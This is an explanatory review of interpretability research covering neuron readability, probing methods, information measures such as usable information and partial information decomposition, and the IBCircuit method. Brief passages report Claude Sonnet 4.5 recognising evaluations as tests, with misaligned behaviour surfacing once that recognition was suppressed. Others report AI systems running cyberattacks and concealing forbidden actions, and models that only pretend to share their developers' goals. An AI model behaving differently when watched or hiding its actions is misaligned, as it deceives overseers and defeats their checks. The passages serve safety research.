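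Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things may have developed each meaning from the previous one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". These estimates come from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata notes that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

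Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, also found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

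*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two critical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal processes.

The toy-model result still shows that superposition can be useful, so the dispute is about how common it is in real networks. If most neurons are readable, researchers could avoid the reconstruction error that a separate dictionary introduces. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a behaviour.

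### From complete explanations to practical uses

Two leading industrial teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which argues that partial understanding had proved useful, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

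Their own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but could not say what a lower error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at revealing unexpected things about a model, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

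Their main example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and it then showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They did not need a full account of how the model recognised a test.

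A commenter on the post objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, citing Newton and Darwin. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and want some researchers to continue with basic science, but they expect too many to choose it because researchers find it the most appealing work.

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. The other four involve studying how models learn, tracing behaviour to its causes over time, using models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. The researchers argue for looking inside models because behavioural tests can miss serious failures, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They also warn that partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence.

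Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this proved difficult, according to its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason to study a model's internals is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

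The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text, such as the natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

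## If information can be read from a layer, does the model use it?

The simplest way to read a property from a network's activations is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from them. To study parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs a language model on many sentences, saves the activations at each word and trains the probe on the correct labels. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so the probe needs some information about the context. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in such studies between 2016 and 2019, which produced a long list of properties that probes could read.

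A probe may identify parts of speech well in new sentences because the probe itself learned the task, rather than because the network had already computed them. Even if the network did compute them, it may not use the information the probe reads.

### Why a layer cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate I(T;Z), where Z is the property. The network computes T from the text X alone, so by the data processing inequality I(T;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z). If different sentences always produce different activations, T also determines the sentence, and therefore

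I(T;Z) = I(X;Z).

Pimentel and colleagues proved that the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The proof assumes that different sentences produce different activations, which is almost always true, as it was for the inputs of the small tanh networks. The same argument applies to a network with random weights if its activations also differ from sentence to sentence. Mutual information therefore cannot show that a layer has gained information about grammar, or that training has added any.

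A probe gives only a lower bound on this quantity:

I(T;Z) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's average loss in bits).

Every error the probe makes lowers the bound, so a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, although most researchers preferred simple probes.

They tested the idea in eleven languages by comparing a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39, so context added only 0.16 bits of information. The BERT probe left less uncertainty than the fastText probe in just five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it left 0.13 bits more. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT than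 for fastText, because BERT's activations determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probe had failed to learn, from about 38,000 training words, how to extract all the information in the activations.

In practice, a probe's score depends both on whether the information is present and on how easy it is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

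### Control tasks

An earlier proposal was to test how much a probe can learn without help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The results for one layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, were:

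| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the large one could have done so mostly by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

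Pimentel and colleagues objected that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questioned the method. Its own kind of probe was the least selective of those it compared, but another of its tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now adapt them to the shortcut a particular probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a successful activation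 above a failed one, for which chance is 0.5. All 50 probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores probes by description length instead of accuracy. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including any needed to describe the probe. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a small probe or a few examples are enough to capture it, so the message is short.

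Voita and Titov measured this length in two ways. One is a prequential code, which sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block. The other is a variational code, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It adds D(Q‖P), Achille and colleagues' measure of the information in the weights, to the probe's loss on the labels.

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. The lengths below come from the prequential code, in thousands of bits:

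| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The variational code also removed unneeded neurons from the probe. Of the 1,000 neurons in each of two hidden layers, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags at layer 0, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was sometimes higher for the real tags and sometimes for the random ones, but description length was always shorter for the real tags.

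This measure can also show the effect of training, which mutual information cannot. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the message grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits, which shows that training had made the parts of speech easier to read.

### Usable information

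Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the reader part of the definition. Let V be the class of predictors a reader may use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about Z is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve:

H_V(Z|T) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[t](z)),

where f[t](z) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label z after seeing t. H_V(Z) is the same minimum for predictors that see nothing. The usable information is the difference:

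I_V(T→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|T).

The class V must include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

The two-bit network shows how far the two can differ. Let Z be the first bit of the input. One layer copies both bits. Another scrambles them, storing the second bit in t₁ and the exclusive-or of the two bits in t₂:

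| Input | Copied layer | Scrambled layer | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The scrambling is invertible, so I(T;Z) is 1 bit for both layers. A linear reader computes a score s = at₁ + bt₂ + c and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid. For the copied layer, it can set b = 0 and c = −a/2. Its predictions then approach certainty as a increases, so the usable information is 1 bit.

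For the scrambled layer, the two inputs with Z = 1 score b + c and a + c, and the two with Z = 0 score c and a + b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, so the average score is the same for the two labels, whatever the reader chooses for a, b and c. The loss on an input is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where m is s if Z = 1 and −s if Z = 0. The four values of m therefore average 0. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss is at least its value at m = 0, which is 1 bit. The reader can do no better than guessing at random, so the usable information is 0.

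A reader with one hidden layer can recover the first bit by computing the exclusive-or of t₁ and t₂, so for that reader the scrambled layer again holds 1 bit.

Processing can therefore increase usable information. If the network computes that exclusive-or in its next layer, the information a linear reader can use rises from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption, which makes a message readable without adding to its mutual information with the sender's plans. They say this violates the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says the inequality still holds, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two statements are compatible because the inequality always holds for mutual information but need not hold for usable information.

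Usable information is also easier to estimate. If V is not too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. McAllester and Stratos's limit does not apply, because the estimate covers only what predictors in V can extract. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the measure as a common scale, in bits, for comparing different situations. It also uses a version for single examples, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input.

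### Which reader is the right one?

The weak point is the choice of V. With an unlimited reader, every layer that preserves the sentence scores the same, as Pimentel and colleagues showed. The usual alternative is a linear reader, but Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that choosing one is an assumption about which format counts as usable. Their example is the retina, whose output contains an object's identity but needs much more processing before a linear reader could extract it.

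The scrambled layer can entirely determine the network's answer if another hidden layer follows it, even though a linear reader finds nothing in it. One argument for linear readers is that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, but the rest of the network is not linear.

Description length penalizes complex probes instead of forbidding them, which avoids a sharp cut-off, but the size of the penalty still depends on the chosen code. V, the set of allowed probes, should match an outsider's tools if the concern is what that outsider could learn from the activations. If the question is what the network can do with the activations, V should resemble the remaining layers, and finding out what those layers compute is a task for mechanistic interpretability.

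### Removing the information

Even if a probe can read information perfectly from a layer, the network may not use that information. In the two-bit network that copies both bits, a linear probe reads the second bit perfectly from t₂, although the output ignores t₂. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a general problem for probing, which relies on what information is present instead of whether the network uses it.

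In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the rest of the model. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

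Their main experiment removed properties from BERT's last layer, where activations have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
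| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well (always guessing the most common label is right about 59% of the time), but removing this information did not hurt the model's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be readable without being important to a prediction.

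Phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in the model. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy most at layer 6, so the model may use boundaries in the middle layers and rely on them little by the last.

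The evidence that BERT uses the other properties is good for coarse parts of speech but weak for grammatical relations. For parts of speech, removing random directions did little damage, and accuracy recovered when the researchers supplied the correct tags and retrained the output step. When words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, as one would expect, because grammar narrows the choice of a conjunction far more than that of a noun. For grammatical relations, the researchers removed 738 of 768 directions, which leaves little of the activations. Removing random directions was almost as harmful, and supplying the correct labels did not fully repair the damage.

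The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after its removal. Removing a single direction is an even weaker test, since the network may store the property in other directions too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this kind of ablation cannot show whether a direction is necessary.

A model can use information that a linear probe cannot detect. In the scrambled two-bit layer, a linear probe for the first bit does no better than chance and amnesic probing would have nothing to remove, yet flipping either neuron flips the answer. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, "the information cannot be used by the model", but this example shows that the claim is not true of linear probes.

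### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science to ask when activations represent a property. Harding gives three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

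The last condition is there because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT's activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it causes later layers to process the input as though it had a label it does not have.

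Mutual information does not measure whether a neuron represents something correctly. Suppose a neuron stores the opposite of the first bit. It still carries 1 bit of information about the first bit, just as a correct copy would. The network's answers will all be wrong if the output copies the neuron and all be right if the output reverses it, so whether the neuron misrepresents the bit depends on how the rest of the network reads it. Baker and colleagues make the same point about a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual system receives as much information as before, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side.

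Harding proposes testing the last two conditions with interventions that ablate the information or correct it. In the "waltzes" example, a researcher would change the activations to indicate a noun and see whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

Not all philosophers accept the full list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) includes nearly the same condition about information and a related one about use, but it omits the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. Many machine-learning researchers use a looser standard and call any layer's activations a representation. That usage is harmless unless someone infers from it that the network relies on everything a probe can read.

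### Unneeded information in the output

An ideal information bottleneck would discard everything irrelevant by the time the network answers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in three models that take images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a certain object, such as a yellow sphere. The pictures were photographs or artificial scenes of three to ten simple shapes, some with added noise or blur.

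They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from the model's hidden layers and from its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. The two highest logits belong to "Yes" and "No". The other logits have practically no effect on the answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the artificial scenes:

| What the probe reads | Object's colour (chance 12%) | Object's size (chance 50%) | Average error in counting other objects (baseline 2.00) |
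|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| All forms of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| As many logits as layers (30 to 40) | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many logits as layers | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

The top two logits reveal very little. They predict the type of noise with only 37 to 51% accuracy, where chance is 33%, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe this accuracy as high. But a few dozen logits reveal the colour almost as well as the best hidden layer does.

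This is partly expected, because most of the questions name the colour and the probe may be reading the question rather than the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues separated details mentioned in the question from unmentioned ones. Probes recovered the mentioned details better, but they also recovered unmentioned ones with high accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers. For the photographs, probes on Qwen's logits could detect whether a person was present when the question was about something else. Their accuracy was 73% with twice as many logits as layers and 92% with 13 times as many, compared with 94% from the best hidden layer.

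Some companies let customers see the top 20 logits for each token. Probes given only these logits recovered the object's colour 36 to 56% of the time, depending on the model, and probes trained on as few as 100 queries did better than chance. Someone without access to a model's internals could therefore learn details of an image that are not in the model's answer.

The study is evidence that these networks keep some information that is not needed for the current answer, but it does not show that this information has no function. A general-purpose model must be able to answer many different questions about the same picture, and Fedzechkina and colleagues note that it is unclear what the target of its bottleneck should be.

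### Which claims need an intervention?

A probe is enough for claims about what someone outside the network can read. Claims about what the network itself does with the information need an intervention:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone can recover this property from the activations | A probe that works on new data |
| The property is easier to read in one layer than in another | The same class of probes on both layers, with a control task or description lengths |
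| Training made the property easier to read | The same comparison with an untrained network |
| The layer contains more information about the property than the input does | None, because the claim is false for any deterministic network |
| The model uses the property | An intervention that changes the property and little else, and a change in the output |
| The model made a mistake because it misrepresented the property | An intervention that corrects the property, and a corrected output |
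| The model does not use the property | Interventions that leave the output unchanged, and evidence that no other copy or format of the property remains |

The hardest claim to support is that a model does not use a property. A linear probe can miss a copy of the property stored in scrambled form, and a backup component can take over when the main one is disabled, as in the indirect-object circuit. So if an intervention leaves the output unchanged, the reason may only be that it missed part of what the model uses.

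## Can information measures find the components that matter?

An intervention can test whether a model uses a component, but researchers must first choose which components to change. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and current models have many more. Measurements taken without changing the network could narrow the search if they identified the heads that matter most. Several recent studies try to identify them by measuring how heads share and combine information.

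### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Let A and B be two parts of a network and Y a target. Mutual information gives the amount that A, B, or both together tell about Y, but not whether A and B tell the same thing. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the total into four amounts:

I(A,B;Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

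Redundant information is available from A alone and also from B alone. Unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. It follows that

I(A;Y) = redundant + unique to A,
I(B;Y) = redundant + unique to B.

The standard example of synergy is again the exclusive-or (XOR). If Y is the XOR of two independent coin flips A and B, then I(A;Y) and I(B;Y) are both 0 but I(A,B;Y) is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. If A and B are instead both copies of Y, the whole bit is redundant. If A copies Y and B is unrelated to it, the bit is unique to A.

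These examples suggest why synergy might help identify important components. Replacing A with random noise destroys all the information A and B carry about their exclusive-or, but it destroys no information when B is a copy of A.

In general, however, there are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to add a definition of one of the amounts. A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets redundancy to the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). The rule compares amounts and ignores content. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and Y is simply the pair of them. Two definitions then give opposite answers, and both satisfy the equations:

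| Definition | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent parts share nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no definition can keep three convenient properties of mutual information at once: the amounts are never negative, relabelling the values changes nothing, and the chain rule holds for a target with several parts.

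### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Studies of the human brain have found more synergy in regions linked to complex thought than in those that handle sensation and movement. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. Their method has five steps:

1. Give the model prompts from six kinds of task, ranging from grammar correction to imagining a future under water, and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
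2. At every token, record the norm (the length) of each attention head's output vector, so that each head becomes a series of numbers.
3. For every pair of heads, decompose the information that their two current norms give about their two norms at the next token.
4. Count as synergy the information that is synergistic at both tokens, and as redundancy the information that is redundant at both.
5. Average each head's scores over all its pairs, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

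In measurements of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers were mostly synergistic and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, the alternative MLP blocks from which the model selects for each token, showed the same pattern. Pythia-1B lacked the pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

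Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then removed heads one after another and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original and damaged models on text generated by the original. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than removing heads in random order. In another test, they added noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they added the noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones.

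They also trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest MATH accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5 above the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of half made no significant difference. The standard deviations measure the spread across only five runs per condition, so a lead of 5 standard deviations may not be a large gain in accuracy.

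They suggest that the contrast arises because supervised fine-tuning mostly memorises, which any part of the network can do, whereas reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the two conditions also differed in training data and algorithm.

### Are norms and pairs enough?

The norm of a head's output leaves out its direction, which usually carries the content. Suppose a head writes one vector for "Mary" and another of the same length for "John". Both have the same norm, so we can't tell from it which name the head passed on. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

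Looking only at pairs can also miss larger combinations. If Y is 1 when an odd number of three fair coin flips come up heads, knowing one or two of the flips gives no information about Y, but knowing all three determines it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) therefore describe the core as evidence about the density of pairwise synergy, not about synergy of every order. The full decomposition is impractical for six or more parts because the number of separate amounts of information grows faster than exponentially.

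A more serious difficulty comes from the minimum rule, which Riedl and Rosas say the study used. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, apply nearly the same method to other models and write out the rule for two time steps. It can be tried on two heads that never interact. Suppose each head holds its own independent random bit, which stays the same from one token to the next. For each combination of past and future, the rule takes the smallest mutual information among the options:

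| Past | Future: A or B | Future: A | Future: B | Future: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Synergy is the value for "A and B" minus the values for A and for B, plus the value for "A or B". Calculating this for each row gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, and applying the same formula to those four results gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits. The persistent redundancy is the top-left entry, 0. Two unrelated heads therefore get 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy.

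A head could thus rank as synergistic because its norm is predictable from its own past and unrelated to the norms of other heads. It is therefore unclear whether the middle layers integrate information or just contain steadier, more independent heads. One check would be to pair a head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt, since any synergy measured between them cannot come from interaction.

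What the information is about also matters. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. The core study instead measures information about the heads' own next norms, so a high score doesn't directly show that the heads carry information about the answer to the prompt.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the final answer as the target, though its components are written reasoning steps rather than attention heads. The method rewrites a problem with different numbers up to 50 times, sorts the text of each step into ten clusters, and estimates how much information about the answer a step shares with earlier steps. On a benchmark with labelled repetitions, it was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a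 simple text-similarity measure. Ten clusters each for the current step, the earlier steps and the answer give 1,000 possible combinations, so 50 samples allow only a rough estimate. Applying the same approach inside a network would require many more samples if it tracked anything more detailed than a norm.

### Would layer position predict the same effects?

The most synergistic heads sit mostly in the middle layers, while random heads come from the whole network. The interventions may therefore have compared middle layers with other layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used no control with the same number of heads in each layer as the synergistic set.

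Other studies have found that position matters without measuring synergy:

- *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a gain of 10.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from training only the layers between 20% and 80% of the way through a model instead of all of them.
- *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) locates the effects of reinforcement learning in the middle-to-late layers of models that take images and text. Freezing the late layers during training substantially reduced performance.
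- Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers and found that skipping middle ones disturbed later computation most.

The supervised result is hard to reconcile with the memorisation account, because choosing layers by position helped in the same setting where choosing heads by synergy did not. But the models and the trained weights differed.

The damage from removing middle layers also depends on the task. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switched off attention in one third of a Falcon model at a time:

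| Attention removed from | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Early third | 4% | 28% |
| Middle third | 0% | 44% |
| Late third | 26% | 55% |

For mathematics, losing the middle third of the layers was worst, but losing the early third was nearly as bad. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, losing the early third was worst. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the accuracy of damaged models only on mathematics, where one would expect the middle layers to look important.

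*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an idea of how much a better control can change the result. It used a different method to select 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B and tested their role in induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing them destroyed 97.1% of the measured ability, while removing the same number of the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%. Removing random heads with the same distribution over layers destroyed 90.5%. Half of these random heads were also in the selected set, because that set included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so this control exaggerates the effect of layer position. Even so, a random control that ignores layers can make a selected group look far more special than it is.

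A fair test of synergy would compare heads within one layer, removing the more synergistic ones in one run and the less synergistic ones in another. Zhang and colleagues repeated the head-removal experiment in Gemma 3 12B and again found that synergistic heads mattered most and redundant ones least, but they too compared heads across the whole model. The interventions so far show that the ranking identifies heads that matter for mathematics, but not that it does so better than layer number would.

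### Redundancy among triples of heads

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, went beyond pairs. For 500 GSM8K examples, Bouchaffra recorded which earlier tokens each head attended to most, and treated that record as the head's output. The interaction information of three heads is

I(A;B|C) − I(A;B),

the amount by which knowing C increases the information that A and B share. It is positive if synergy outweighs redundancy and negative if redundancy outweighs synergy. For an exclusive-or and its two inputs it is 1 bit. Every triple that Bouchaffra computed in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama gave a negative value. For GPT-2 and BERT, all the triples came from the first layer.

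This result is compatible with the claim by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that language models contain a synergistic core. They also found redundancy in the early layers, and they measured how norms change from token to token, whereas Bouchaffra measured how attention varies from example to example. Some synergy can also be present when the balance is negative.

The agreement about early layers is weak evidence, however, because Bouchaffra's estimates had reached their ceiling. Almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer shared 6.215 nats of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The estimate reaches this value whenever each of 500 examples gives each head a unique record, even if the heads attend to completely different things. The same saturation ruins estimates of I(T;Y) in small networks. It also affects triples, because if each of the three records identifies the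 example, their interaction information is −6.215 nats whatever the heads do. Bouchaffra reports −5.403 for a triple in GPT-2, but that triple includes a head with a less varied record, and the lowest values for pairs in that layer are about 5.4. The measurement therefore cannot show whether these heads are redundant.

Bouchaffra also used the measurements to choose which heads to remove, scoring each head's importance as its entropy plus half the sum of the information it shared with each other head in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. Random removal sometimes did better when the share was below about 12%. The score seems to find some heads that the model can do without, but probably not because they are redundant. Sharing information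 with other heads raises a head's score, so the method tends to keep duplicates and remove heads whose attention varies little.

### IBCircuit: learning where noise does no harm

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the intervention part of the search. It adds noise to every component at once and learns how much can be added to each before the model's output changes.

For an attention head with output tᵢ, they substitute

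t̂ᵢ = λᵢtᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)εᵢ,

where λᵢ is a learned number between 0 and 1, and εᵢ is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's outputs over a batch of prompts. At λᵢ = 1 the head works normally, and at 0 it produces only noise. If one of its activations is normally distributed, the noisy version holds ½ log₂(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²) bits about the original. That is 3.2 bits for λ = 0.9, 0.5 bits for 0.5 and 0.01 bits for 0.1. A second version of the method gives each connection between components its own λ.

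The objective adapts the information bottleneck. With C for the noisy components, G for the original ones and Y for the intact model's output, it minimises

−I(C;Y) + βI(C;G),

so here β multiplies the cost of keeping information. Neither term is practical to compute, so Bian and colleagues replace both with bounds:

I(C;Y) ≥ −average of [D(y‖y_C) + H(y)],
I(C;G) ≤ D(q(C|G)‖p(C)).

In the first bound, y is the intact model's distribution over possible next tokens and y_C is the noisy model's. In the second, q is the distribution of the noisy components given the originals, and p is a fixed Gaussian distribution. H(y) does not depend on the noise, so training minimises

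average D(y‖y_C) + β D(q(C|G)‖p(C)).

The first term penalises noise that changes the output, and the second penalises components that let too much through. After training, the researchers choose how many components they want and set a threshold on λ that keeps at most that number.

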